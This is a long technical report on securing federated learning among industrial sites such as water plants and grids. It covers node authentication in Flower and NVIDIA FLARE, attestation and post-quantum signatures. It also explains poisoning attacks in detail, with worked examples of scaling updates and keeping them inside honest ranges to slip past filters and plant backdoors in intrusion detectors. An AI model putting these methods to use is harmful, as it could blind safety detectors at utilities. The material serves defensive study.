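Flower is a widely used open-source framework for federated learning, and its *Authenticate SuperNodes* describes two ways to authenticate nodes. In the automatic mode, which needs no configuration, the server checks a signed timestamp in every request. This blocks replays and prevents one machine from posing as another that has already connected, but it does not restrict who may connect. An attacker could connect eleven Sybil nodes by generating a new key pair for each.

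In the managed mode, an administrator registers each node's public key in advance, and the server refuses nodes with unregistered keys. The operator has to switch this mode on when starting the server, and it works only over TLS. If someone steals plant 7's key, the administrator can permanently unregister the node, and the plant then needs a new key pair to rejoin.

Pilot projects tend to start with Flower's default settings, which leave this protection off. The signature check at the Polish wind and solar farms was also available but unused. Until someone turns the protection on, only a firewall or private network can keep outsiders away from the Flower server.

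NVIDIA FLARE, another open-source framework, starts from a closed list of members. An administrator runs a provisioning tool that creates a root certificate authority and a "startup kit" for every server, site and user. According to NVIDIA, each kit contains the root certificate, the participant's own certificate and its private key. The certificates are valid for 360 days. Sites use mutual TLS by default but can choose ordinary TLS if their network rules interfere.

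FLARE adds a check that works in either mode. After a node logs in, the server issues a token and signs it together with the node's name, and the node attaches both token and signature to every later message. Anyone who copied them could send messages as that node. NVIDIA tells sites never to share them.

The kits are a weak point of the original procedure because the administrator's computer creates every plant's private key, and the administrator must then deliver it. NVIDIA's documentation mentions file transfer and email as options for delivery. A signature on the kit shows whether anyone has altered it, but does not stop someone who can read the email from copying the key.

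With a newer procedure, the project administrator no longer needs to handle anyone else's private key. In NVIDIA's *Cert Command*, the site creates its private key and a certificate request by running a command on the machine that will own the key. NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* describes how the administrator then approves the request and returns a signed package. However, anyone who stole the root certificate's private key could still issue certificates to any number of fictitious plants, and the root certificate is valid for ten years by default.

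### The FLARE flaws of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 NVIDIA disclosed three vulnerabilities in FLARE, all fixed in version 2.7.2, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). The most serious was in the Dashboard, the web interface where an administrator can invite and approve sites, and members can download their startup kits. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) lists it as an authorization bypass that affects every version before 2.7.2 and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. An attacker without an account could gain privileges, read or alter data, run code or disable the service.

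The second flaw affected FOBS, the component that turns models and updates into messages and back. NVIDIA had presented FOBS as the safe alternative to Pickle, Python's standard method, which can execute code hidden in a message. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) records that a malicious FOBS message could make the receiving program rebuild objects from data it should not trust (unsafe deserialization), which might let the sender run code. The flaw had a severity of 8.8, affected all versions before 2.7.2, and required only low privileges to exploit. CISA's entry in the record, dated 29 April, listed no known exploitation.

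stack.watch's *NVIDIA Flare SDK Improper Input Validation Path Traversal (CVE-2026-24204)* (2026) describes the remaining flaw, which could disclose information to an attacker with a low-privilege account.

A bypass in the Dashboard is particularly serious because members rely on that software to decide who belongs to the federation. Correctly issued certificates give little assurance if an outsider can alter the system that issues them. The FOBS flaw matters because organisations in a federation have to exchange messages, and a flaw in reading those messages could let an attacker use a false update to break into the receiving system. Installing version 2.7.2 or later fixes these flaws, but plants that postpone updates until the next maintenance shutdown may run vulnerable software for months.

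### Keys in hardware and evidence of the software

An intruder who gains full control of a computer can usually copy a private key stored as a file. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that holds the key and signs on request without revealing it. Manufacturers can install such a key before a device leaves the factory, as NVIDIA does with a network switch. The switch's private key stays in the TPM, and a chain of certificates links the matching public key to NVIDIA's own root authority.

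A key installed by the manufacturer shows that a device is genuine, but not that it belongs to a given plant. The operator still has to keep a list of which device went to which site, and remove any device that is stolen or resold.

A TPM can also provide evidence of what software a machine has started, a procedure called attestation. It begins when the machine powers up. Before one program starts the next, it computes a hash of that program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes. The TPM combines each new fingerprint $m$ with the value already in one of its registers:

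$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every program in the chain and on their order. Malicious software that starts late can't restore the earlier value, because nobody knows how to reverse the hash function. When the coordinator sends a nonce, the TPM signs it together with the register values, and the coordinator compares those values with the ones from a known good installation.

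Plants could demand the same evidence from the coordinator. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated system for agriculture, attests the cloud server that processes the farms' data. The server runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The evidence covers the server's operating-system kernel, its boot configuration and the program it runs, which outsiders can compare with the published open-source version.

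*Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (Singh, Roy and So, 2025) requires industrial devices to pass attestation at the start of every training round. "Zero trust" means that a device has to prove itself each time, even if it is on the internal network. Each device sends a hash of its identity, the time, a nonce and its boot measurements, all signed by its TPM. An intermediate server checks the signature, rejects messages older than 60 seconds and compares the measurements with the expected ones. It also looks up the device's trust score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.7 for new devices. The server quarantines any device whose score falls below 0.6.

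A failed attestation halves the score, so a single failure quarantines even a device with a perfect record. To return, the device must pass five attestations in a row. A routine firmware update changes the measurements and would make the device fail attestation, so the manufacturer must sign a description of each update and the operator must register it beforehand.

Verifying one device took 4.2 milliseconds on average, and attestation added only 0.4 seconds to a training round of about 28 seconds with 100 devices. The system detected every impersonation or replay attempt and wrongly rejected 0.003% of attestations from honest devices. Over 100 rounds with 100 devices, that rate amounts to less than one mistaken rejection.

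These measurements come from a TPM emulator, which is ordinary software, so they test the protocol but not whether an intruder could extract a key from a real chip. Singh and colleagues expect a hardware TPM to add 5 to 15 milliseconds per attestation. They estimate the chance of accepting a forged attestation at below one in ten million, based on the strength of the signature method rather than on millions of attempted forgeries.

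In their test of fraudulent updates, 30% of the devices trained on deliberately mislabelled data. The intrusion detector's accuracy was 67.8% without attestation and 68.1% with it. The complete system reached 93.2%, mostly because a separate filter examined the updates. Attestation made almost no difference because the dishonest devices had genuine TPMs and had started the expected software. Boot measurements don't cover the data that the software later reads, and they can also miss an intruder who breaks into a running program after startup.

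### Identity in plants that last for decades

Plant 7's node may prove its own identity and still train on readings from devices that can't prove theirs. In February 2026 CISA published guidance on this problem, subtitled "Why Johnny Can't Authenticate". MeriTalk reports that many operators still use industrial protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks, so an attacker can impersonate a device or change a message on its way to one. Secure versions have existed for more than twenty years. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) says that CISA interviewed plant owners and operators to find out why so few use them.

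Instead of replacing old equipment, an operator can put a gateway in front of it to authenticate and protect its traffic. This improves security, but as Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes, it doesn't protect communication beyond the gateway's coverage. Singh and colleagues likewise propose that a gateway attest on behalf of legacy devices. The coordinator could then verify that the gateway was running the right software, but not whether a level sensor behind it was reporting the true level or whether someone had connected a laptop in the sensor's place.

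Operators also worry that security measures will interrupt the process. A controller that refuses a command because a certificate has expired could cause an accident. Guidance for buyers of OT products on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recommends certificates that "fail loudly" when they expire but allow critical processes to continue. A training node can follow a stricter rule. If plant 7's certificate expires, the coordinator can refuse the plant's updates until someone renews the certificate. The plant misses some rounds of training, but its pumps and existing detector keep running.

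Revocation, the cancellation of a certificate before it expires, is straightforward when every node connects to one coordinator, because only that server needs the current list of revoked certificates. It is harder in hierarchical and peer-to-peer federations, where other servers or nodes need the list too. A district server at a remote substation that has been offline for a week may still accept a certificate that the administrator revoked on the first day. Certificates that last only a few days would shorten this period, but a plant that was offline for longer could not renew in time and would have to enrol again by hand.

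Critical infrastructure often stays in service for more than 20 or 30 years, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026). FLARE's certificates last 360 days, so a node that lasted 25 years would need about 25 renewals, probably by several generations of staff and contractors.

Over such periods the signature method itself may fail. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate private keys from the public keys in common use today, and its owner could then sign as any plant. The danger is remote for a model that trains this year, because a forged signature does harm only if someone still accepts it. But CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) explains that manufacturers build signature and validation methods into devices, and a device installed now may still be in use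 when those methods are no longer safe.

Post-quantum signatures rely on mathematical problems that researchers believe quantum computers can't solve efficiently. Castiglione and colleagues compared ML-DSA-87, a method that the US standards institute NIST has approved, with a common elliptic-curve method:

| | Elliptic curve (ECDSA-P256) | Post-quantum (ML-DSA-87) |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 65 bytes | 2,592 bytes |
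| Signature | 71 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Time to sign | 0.045 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Time to verify | 0.075 ms | 0.94 ms |

The signature is 65 times larger, but it is still small next to a model. An autoencoder with a million four-byte parameters takes up 4 million bytes, more than 800 times the size of the signature. For ten nodes and a server, the signatures add 0.04 seconds per round at 10 megabits per second and about 4 seconds at 0.1 megabits per second, which an old radio link might offer. The whole verification step took 4.8 seconds in the complete system, mainly because the server first had to convert and hash a large image model. The tests ran on a fast workstation, and industrial computers would be slower, but the delay is acceptable for a federation that trains overnight.

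Replacing the old signature method will probably be harder than running the new one. An administrator can update the coordinator in an afternoon, but a gateway's TPM supports only the methods its maker built in or is willing to add. Operators buying gateways today should ask whether the maker can change the signature method later.

### The identity gate and the genuine members who passed it

Few experiments have measured how much identity checks protect the model itself. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) measured this in a federation of ten simulated hospitals, the same size as the federation of ten water plants. It divided 546,028 admissions among the hospitals, which trained a model to estimate each patient's risk of dying in hospital. Between 2 and 15 Sybil nodes tried to join from round 10 onwards.

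A hospital passes the "identity gate" by showing its licence to a trusted issuer, such as a health ministry. The issuer signs a credential for the hospital's key, with an expiry date. In every round, the hospital registers a hash of its update on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member controls. The coordinator uses an update only if its hash matches one that a credentialed hospital has registered.

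The gate rejected all 15,785 attempts by Sybil nodes to register an update during training. In separate tests, it rejected expired credentials, credentials that belonged to another hospital, and credentials reused after the issuer had revoked them. It also rejected an update that did not match its registered hash.

Tertulino and colleagues measured the model by its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the runs below, the attackers swapped "died" and "survived" in their training records, and the coordinator used plain averaging.

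| Attackers | AUC without the gate | AUC with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Sybil nodes (33%) | 0.741 | 0.872 |
| 10 Sybil nodes (50%) | 0.250 | 0.873 |
| The largest genuine hospital | not tested | 0.746 |
| The two largest genuine hospitals | not tested | 0.411 |

The gate kept a federation attacked by Sybil nodes as accurate as one without attackers. It did nothing against genuine hospitals that sent false updates, since it was designed to admit them. In one division of the data, the largest hospital held 105,576 admissions, about 19% of the total, and FedAvg weighted its false update in proportion. The averages also hide large differences between the three runs. With one dishonest hospital, two runs ended at 0.886 and 0.874, while the third fell to 0.480. With two dishonest hospitals, the runs ended at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. A score near 0.2 means the model usually ranked survivors as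 at higher risk than patients who died.

Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary certificates and mutual TLS would have kept out Sybil nodes just as well as the blockchain gate, at negligible cost, provided that the issuer is honest and nobody steals its signing key. The blockchain adds a membership record that every member can inspect. At the prices they assumed, it would cost about $28 per round on the main Ethereum network and $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum.

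Certificates are a reasonable choice for ten utilities that trust their coordinator. If they don't trust it, they have good reason to want some kind of shared record, because a malicious coordinator that also issues the certificates could secretly enrol nodes of its own.

For the water plants, a valid certificate and a fresh signature prove that someone with access to plant 7's key sent these exact numbers in this round. Attestation also shows that the machine started the expected software. None of these checks shows whether the telemetry was real, whether the plant has as many records as it reports, or whether an intruder is controlling the machine. The attacker whom Nijsse and colleagues describe, who controls three of the ten plants and trains the detector to ignore a planned attack, would pass all of these checks.

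Hardware keys do help with recovery after such an intrusion. An intruder can make plant 7's TPM sign updates during the break-in, but cannot copy the key and keep signing from elsewhere. If the key was stored in an ordinary file, the administrator has to assume the intruder copied it and must revoke the key.

Identity checks also limit the attacker to the plants they have actually broken into, and rules that follow the majority depend on that limit. When Tertulino and colleagues combined the gate with the median, the AUC stayed at about 0.893 with 5, 10 or 15 Sybil nodes sending random updates, and also with one or two dishonest hospitals. Without the gate, the median failed once half the participants were Sybil nodes. However, the dishonest hospitals in this test did not disguise their updates, and they tried to spoil the whole model, which is easier to notice than a single blind spot.

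## How does a fraudulent update damage the shared model?

An intruder or dishonest employee who controls plant 7's training machine can pass the identity checks. They can then falsify the training data, the resulting update, or the amount of data the plant reports using.

Some attackers want to make the model worse, perhaps to discredit the federation or hold back a rival. Others want it to make one specific mistake, such as raising no alarm during one kind of intrusion. An ordinary accuracy test misses that mistake unless the test data include that kind of intrusion.

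### False training data

The simplest method is label flipping, in which an attacker changes the labels in the training records. A fault classifier learns from windows of telemetry that someone has labeled "healthy" or "about to fail". If an attacker swaps these labels at plant 7, the plant's own training software calculates an update that makes the model more likely to confuse the two conditions. The attacker needs only write access to the stored records. The update also tends to have a normal size, because unaltered software produced it.

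The water plants' autoencoder trains without labels, so instead of flipping labels the attacker passes off recordings of an attack as normal operation, as in the threat model of Nijsse and colleagues. Suppose normal windows have a reconstruction error of about 0.02, the alarm sounds at 0.05, and a manipulation of the pumps produces an error of 0.30. After enough training on recordings of that manipulation, the network may reconstruct it with an error of 0.04, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

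The false recordings can also corrupt the alarm threshold. If a plant sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on its "normal" data, the threshold falls among the attack recordings' errors once those recordings make up slightly more than 1% of the data. An attacker without suitable recordings can fabricate telemetry or add noise to real readings.

Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2020. That year, the workshop paper *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* planted a backdoor, a hidden flaw that only particular inputs trigger, in an intrusion detector for internet-connected devices. *WeiDetect* (2025), which proposes a defence for network intrusion detectors, cites that paper.

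False data have a limited effect because the attacker can't choose the model's parameters directly. In *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Zhang and Sikdar (2025) say this is why data poisoning succeeds less often than altering the update.

### Altered updates

An attacker who fully controls the training machine can edit the update before sending it. Reversing the update's sign pushes the shared model away from what honest training would produce. Replacing the update with random numbers adds noise. Enlarging the update overcomes the averaging that would otherwise dilute it.

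Suppose ten plants have equal weights of 0.1, one parameter stands at 0.50, and the attacker at plant 7 wants it to be 0.80. An update of +0.30 would move the shared value by only 0.03. The attacker therefore multiplies the change by ten and sends +3.00:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.50 + 0.1 \times 3.00 + 0.1 \sum_{i \neq 7} \Delta_i$$

Once training has settled, the honest updates are small and roughly cancel out, so the new value is about 0.80. If each of the nine honest plants sent +0.02, the new value would be 0.818. The attacker replaces the shared model with its own in a single round by scaling its update this way for every parameter. In general, the multiplier is one divided by the attacker's weight.

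The replacement can be an accurate model with a backdoor. The attacker trains it on normal data plus some deliberately mislabeled records that contain a trigger, such as an unusual temperature reading. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

In the attack tested in *Entente*, a compromised organisation adds malicious connections to its network logs after collecting them, trains on the altered logs, and multiplies its update by a constant to enlarge it. An attacker who already controls the node does not need to surround each malicious connection with innocent-looking ones, as an outside attacker poisoning the data would.

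### False claims about the contribution

If nine plants each send an update $u$ and a tenth, a free rider that skips the training, sends zero, the average is $0.9u$, so progress slows slightly. The loss of the free rider's data may be more harmful. If it is the only plant with recordings of a certain valve fault, the shared detector never learns about that fault.

A free rider can also hide that it has done no training. It receives the shared model every round, so it can subtract the previous version from the current one, add a little noise, and send the result as its own update. This update looks plausible because it resembles the average of everyone's recent updates.

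Inflating the record count can partly take the place of enlarging the update. Suppose nine plants train on 1,000 rows each, and a tenth, which also has 1,000, claims 9,000. FedAvg gives it a weight of

$$\frac{9{,}000}{9 \times 1{,}000 + 9{,}000} = 0.5$$

and reduces each honest plant's weight from 10% to 5.6%. The table shows how larger claims make enlargement less necessary.

| Rows claimed by the tenth plant | Its weight | Multiplier needed to replace the model |
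|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (true) | 10% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 25% | 4 |
| 9,000 | 50% | 2 |
| 81,000 | 90% | 1.1 |

A false count therefore also helps hide a fraudulent update, since a coordinator that looks only for oversized updates might accept a doubled one. The count is hard to dispute because a plant that records its sensors every second has sixty times as many rows as one that records every minute over the same period. Weighting all plants equally would make lying about the count pointless, but a plant with one month of data would then influence the model as much as one with ten years.

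### How attackers keep updates within the honest spread

Crude attacks are easy to notice. Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, simulated four microgrids, small power networks that can run separately from the main grid. Enlarged updates deviated from the honest reference by about 131 times the size of an honest update, compared with 62 times for random noise and 29 times for reversed updates.

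A careful attacker doesn't need to see the other plants' updates to avoid this. Its own honest update gives a reasonable idea of what normal looks like. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, use this idea in an attack with four steps:

1. The node trains honestly and keeps the resulting update.
2. It calculates a harmful change and adds it to the honest update.
3. It rescales the sum to the same overall length as the honest update. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all parameters.
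4. It limits each parameter's change to within 0.85 standard deviations of a running average of the node's own earlier honest updates.

Suppose plant 7's honest updates to one parameter average +0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The permitted range is then 0.066 to 0.134. The attacker would like to send −0.50 but sends 0.066, which is 0.034 below the plant's average. With a weight of 0.1, this moves the shared value by 0.0034 per round. Over 100 rounds the shift could reach 0.34 if the honest plants did nothing to correct it. They usually correct some of it, so the attacker makes the most progress on parameters that the honest plants' data hardly affect. Zheng and Chen don't claim that an update within the range will always be accepted.

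Zhang and Sikdar attack a model that classifies power-quality problems, aiming to make it mistake one class for another. The malicious node relabels its examples of the first class as the second and disguises the change by keeping its parameters close in size to an honest model's during training. If it has no examples of the first class, it generates artificial measurements with a second neural network and uses the shared model, which every node receives, to check whether they resemble that class. Zhang and Sikdar report that this worked more often than earlier attacks and preserved accuracy for the other classes. In a real grid, such a mistake could make a damaging disturbance look harmless, so the utility would not look for its cause.

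An attacker may also want to control how much damage it does. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) borrows a method from control engineering, in which a controller repeatedly measures how far a system is from a target and corrects the difference. Here the system is the federation's training, and the target is a model degraded by a chosen amount. The attacker can adjust how fast the model approaches the target and change the target during training. If a detector slowly lost a few points of accuracy, operators might blame ageing sensors rather than a partner.

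Uneven data make all of these disguises easier, and *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) points out that changing conditions also make detection harder. An unusual update from plant 7 in August may come from an attacker or from summer demand in a holiday town.

### How long the damage lasts

Removing plant 7 from the federation stops its future updates but leaves its past ones in the shared model. Whether the damage fades depends on whether the honest plants' data reveal it. As a simple illustration, suppose an attack has pushed a parameter a distance $d$ from its best value, and each honest round closes a fraction $c$ of the gap. After $k$ rounds the remaining distance is

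$$d_k = d\,(1-c)^k$$

Training on honest plants' records removes a fraction $c$ of the damage each round. General degradation causes errors on ordinary records, which every honest plant has, so $c$ is fairly large. If it is 0.2, 11% of the damage remains after ten rounds. A backdoor causes errors only when its trigger is present, and honest plants may have no records that contain the trigger, so $c$ can be much smaller. If it is 0.01, 90% of the damage remains after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred.

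Real networks are less predictable, because the same parameters serve many purposes and ordinary training may disturb a backdoor. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, cites Neurotoxin, an attack designed to avoid this by placing the backdoor in parameters that honest training seldom changes. Most experiments on industrial tasks keep the attacker in the federation until training ends, so they provide little evidence about whether a model recovers after the attacker leaves.

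The damage also depends on timing. If the attacker sends the fraudulent update in the last round, no honest training follows to correct the flaw. The finished detector keeps it until someone retrains the detector or restores an earlier copy, which may take months in a plant.

### Missed intrusions

Experiments on intrusion detection differ in how much harm they find dishonest nodes can do. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation of ten oilfield sites, two attackers made the shared detector worse than the ones each site could train alone. Huang, Otal and Canbaz (2024), in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments*, found a much smaller effect. They trained a detector for attacks on DNP3, a protocol utilities use to monitor and control remote equipment. Training ran on three to five small Nvidia computers coordinated by a Raspberry Pi.

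One of the three to five nodes was dishonest. It gave random wrong labels to 70% of its records in six of the 11 traffic categories. The shared model's accuracy, about 70% without an attack, fell only slightly. The dishonest node's own results suffered most, and the other nodes were less affected as their number grew.

This attack was mild because random wrong labels partly cancel out and the node did not enlarge its update. The hardware was real, but the researchers divided a single collection of 7,326 records among the nodes. Overall accuracy can also drop only slightly when accuracy in one category drops a lot. If that category contained forged commands to open circuit breakers, the detector might miss an attack that could cut off a district's electricity.

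*BRFID* (2026) shows that the way a federation combines its models can matter more than the attacker's share of the nodes. One of three nodes flipped labels in its part of CICIDS2017, a widely used collection of ordinary network traffic. Each node trained 100 decision trees, and the combined detector took a majority vote among all 300. The 200 honest trees consistently outvoted the attacker's 100, so shared accuracy stayed within 0.02 percentage points of 99.96%. The accuracy of the attacker's own model fell to 84% when it flipped 60% of its labels. The attacker also can't gain influence by enlarging its update, because each tree gets one vote. The water plants' autoencoder needs averaging, so it lacks this protection.

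### Wrong forecasts

Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, studied load forecasting using smart-meter readings from real households in New South Wales. Each of the 20 nodes had data from an actual building, so the differences between nodes were more realistic than in most such experiments. As a deliberate stress test, the buildings trained in groups of two, so one dishonest building made up half of its group.

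The attacker added either random noise or learned noise to its energy readings. To produce the learned noise, it trained its own forecasting model on clean data, then trained a second network to find limited changes to the readings that would increase the first model's error as much as possible. In a separate backdoor attack, it altered only the readings between 10:30 and 12:30. The table shows how much the honest buildings' forecast errors rose at the highest noise level, with the backdoor's effect measured during those two hours.

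| Forecast | Poisoning, random noise | Poisoning, learned noise | Backdoor, random noise | Backdoor, learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | +20% | +46% | +14% | +9% |
| Solar generation | +41% | +131% | +18% | +48% |
| Demand minus solar | +27% | +27% | +24% | +26% |

Learned noise did far more harm to the solar forecasts, but it wasn't always worse than random noise. The harm also depended on the type of model. At the highest level of learned noise, the solar forecast error rose by 152% in a simple neural network and by 109% in one that combined several specialised parts.

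If the model wrongly forecasts a sunny midday, a battery controller may discharge the battery in the morning and then have too little solar power to recharge it. The building then has to buy electricity in the evening, when demand is highest. One building's mistake hardly affects the grid, but buildings that share a model may all err in the same direction, and the grid operator has to make up the difference. Sievers and colleagues describe effects on storage and grid balancing, but they measured forecast errors rather than battery use or power flows.

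*Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to the power grid, describes an earlier experiment of this kind and notes that adding participants dilutes each attacker's influence but gives attackers more places to break in. Most of that dilution is lost when the groups have only two members.

### Late repairs and rejected parts

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks on the same predictive-maintenance task. The data came from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of jet engines that run until they fail. The researchers divided 200 engines equally among four artificial airlines, one of them dishonest. The model used 17 sensor channels to predict how many operating cycles an engine had left, capped at 125, and whether it would fail within 30 cycles. The researchers then repeated the experiment with six airlines,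 still with one attacker.

The table gives the typical error of the remaining-life prediction (the root-mean-square error) in cycles under FedAvg, averaged over five runs.

| What the dishonest node did | Error with four nodes | Error with six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Swapped the "about to fail" labels | 28.7 | 18.6 |
| Reversed and doubled its update | 73.6 | 36.4 |
| Reversed its update and enlarged it tenfold | 84.0 | 84.0 |
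| Planted a backdoor | 16.9 | 16.9 |

The label flip did not change the remaining-life figures in the training data, but it still made the remaining-life predictions worse, because the model uses the same internal layers to predict both the labels and remaining life.

The doubled update probably did so much harm because the nodes had different engines. If all four nodes had computed the same change $u$, three honest updates and the attacker's $-2u$ would still have added up to $+u$, and the model would have improved slowly. But two of the four, including the attacker's, held engines from a fleet with an additional type of fault. For that fleet, the attacker's $-2u$ outweighed the one honest node's $+u$. With six nodes, two honest ones shared the attacker's type of fleet, and the damage was much smaller.

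The same could happen to the water plants. If only plant 7 and one other plant disinfect with ozone, plant 7 has far more than a tenth of the influence over what the detector learns about ozone equipment.

The backdoor is the most worrying result because the error hardly changed. The trigger was an unusually low temperature reading at the outlet of the engine's high-pressure compressor in the last cycle of the window. The dishonest node inserted this reading into 30% of its training windows and labelled those engines perfectly healthy. It then trained normally and did not enlarge its update. With four nodes, the final model classified 94.9% of the failing engines as healthy when the trigger was present. The F1 score for imminent faults fell from 0.89 on clean data to 0.09 on data with the trigger.

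With six nodes, the backdoor's success rate fell to 45.8%, though it varied widely between runs. On a harder set of engines running under six operating conditions, the success rate reached 99.9% with four nodes. An airline that relied on such a model could leave a failing engine in service whenever a faulty or manipulated sensor read too cold. Mitra and colleagues chose the trigger because it worked in the simulation, and they have not checked whether such a reading could occur in a real engine.

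Keeping part of the model private did not protect the honest nodes. In another experiment, each node shared the internal layers but trained its own output layers, similar to Siemens's proposal to keep some parameters local. The backdoor worked about as often at the honest nodes (63% on average) as at the attacker's own (62%), because it was in the shared layers. The backdoor apparently took many rounds to build up. In a run where the researchers kept the model from round 11, it worked 14% of the time at honest nodes. In a run where they kept the model from round 45, it always worked.

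Label flipping seemed to do far more harm in a study of additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). In *Federated Learning for Defect Detection in Additive Manufacturing*, Ahmmed, Isanaka and colleagues (2025) recorded a machine that melts titanium powder with a laser. A simple classifier had to recognise three conditions: normal operation, no powder and no laser. The researchers divided their laboratory recordings among five simulated factories, and the first factory changed 90% of its "normal" labels to "no powder".

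The shared model was 35.07% accurate when trained with all five factories. A filter then excluded the first factory and also the second, which was honest. The model reached 98.05% when trained with the remaining three.

The difference of 63 percentage points probably overstates the attack's effect. Before the attack, the models that the first two factories trained alone were only 45% and 50% accurate, while the other three factories' models were 96% to 100% accurate. Excluding the first two factories therefore removed the poorest data along with the false labels. Ahmmed and colleagues report no result for all five factories without an attack, so their results don't separate the effect of the false labels from that of the poor data.

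The direction of the flip determines the physical harm. Ahmmed and colleagues warn that label flipping could let damaged components pass inspection and cause life-threatening failures. Their own attack, however, would make the model mistake normal operation for missing powder and raise false alarms. A factory would stop the machine or scrap good parts, which is expensive but easy to notice. Changing "no powder" to "normal" would be more dangerous.

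### Bad control decisions

The output of a detector or forecasting model usually informs decisions made by people or other software, but some models choose actions themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action. Several sites can train a shared policy by exchanging updates, as they would for a detector.

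Federated reinforcement learning gives an attacker additional options. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes malicious participants that act at random or send noise as their policy updates. In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023) manipulated a dishonest participant's learning environment and proved that this can worsen the shared policy. In a factory, an attacker could falsify the energy readings used to calculate the reward, so that the policy learns to prefer wasteful settings.

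*Distributed Attacks over Federated Reinforcement Learning-enabled Cell Sleep Control* (2023) trained base stations in a simulated mobile-phone network to switch themselves off when traffic was low. At an average load of 70 megabits per second, a malicious station with false data reduced the network's energy efficiency by 18%, and a backdoor reduced it by 52%.

A similar weakness affects electricity pricing. In *Adversarial poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning-driven energy pricing*, a program learned to set prices for microgrids while an attacker altered the data from a small fraction of their controllers. Larger alterations made the program operate at a loss. Customers paid more for energy and used their batteries less, and peak demand rose. The learning was shared but not federated, so the attacker falsified data rather than updates.

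The microgrid policies that Peivand and Nosratabadi trained can charge batteries, change power exchanges with neighbours and disconnect a microgrid from the others. A corrupted policy might disconnect a healthy microgrid and leave some customers without power, or keep a compromised one connected. In the poisoning test, the researchers measured how far false updates distorted the combined model, but not the effect on voltages or customers.

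An attacker may need to target only some of the situations a participant encounters during training. In Zheng and Chen's experiments, 10 of 30 participants were malicious, and the tasks were standard computer exercises such as landing a simulated spacecraft. The researchers calculated each harmful update from a selection of the situations that participant had encountered. In the landing task, with a coordinator that filtered updates, using all situations lowered the final score by 37 points. Using a random 5.7% lowered it by 92 points, and using the 5.7% where the policy was least certain what to do lowered it by 148, because a small change has the most effect where the policy could easily have chosen differently.

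Under plain averaging, the same attack gave erratic results. It lowered the score by 351 points in a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, but by fewer than two in a pole-balancing task. In the landing task, the attacked policy scored 57 points higher than the clean one. Each result is an average of only three runs. Keeping the updates small to disguise them also makes them less reliably harmful.

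## Can the coordinator filter out fraudulent updates?

The coordinator can compare the ten water plants' updates, although it can't inspect their data. If seven updates raise a parameter slightly and three cut it drastically, the three are suspect. Robust aggregation replaces FedAvg's weighted mean with a rule that limits the influence of such outliers.

A single node can control the weighted mean by enlarging its update. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that the same is true of any rule that adds up the updates using fixed weights. Researchers call a node "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether because of an attacker, a crash or a software fault.

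### Median, trimmed mean and norm clipping

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. The coordinator sorts the values that the $n$ nodes sent for parameter $k$ and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if $n$ is even:

$$\Delta_k = \operatorname{med}\{\Delta_{1,k}, \dots, \Delta_{n,k}\}$$

The trimmed mean discards the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest values and averages the rest, where $U_k$ is the set of nodes whose values remain:

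$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i \in U_k} \Delta_{i,k}$$

Norm clipping works on the whole update. If its length exceeds a limit $C$, the coordinator shrinks it to that length without changing its direction, and then averages as usual:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_i = \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

Suppose seven honest plants send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0 for one parameter, an average of 1.0. In a crude attack, the other three plants each send −10. In a discreet attack, they each send 0.8, the lowest honest value.

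| Rule | Result of the crude attack | Result of the discreet attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.30 | 0.94 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, three values removed at each end | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Trimmed mean, two values removed at each end | −0.88 | 0.92 |
| Mean after clipping to a length of 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

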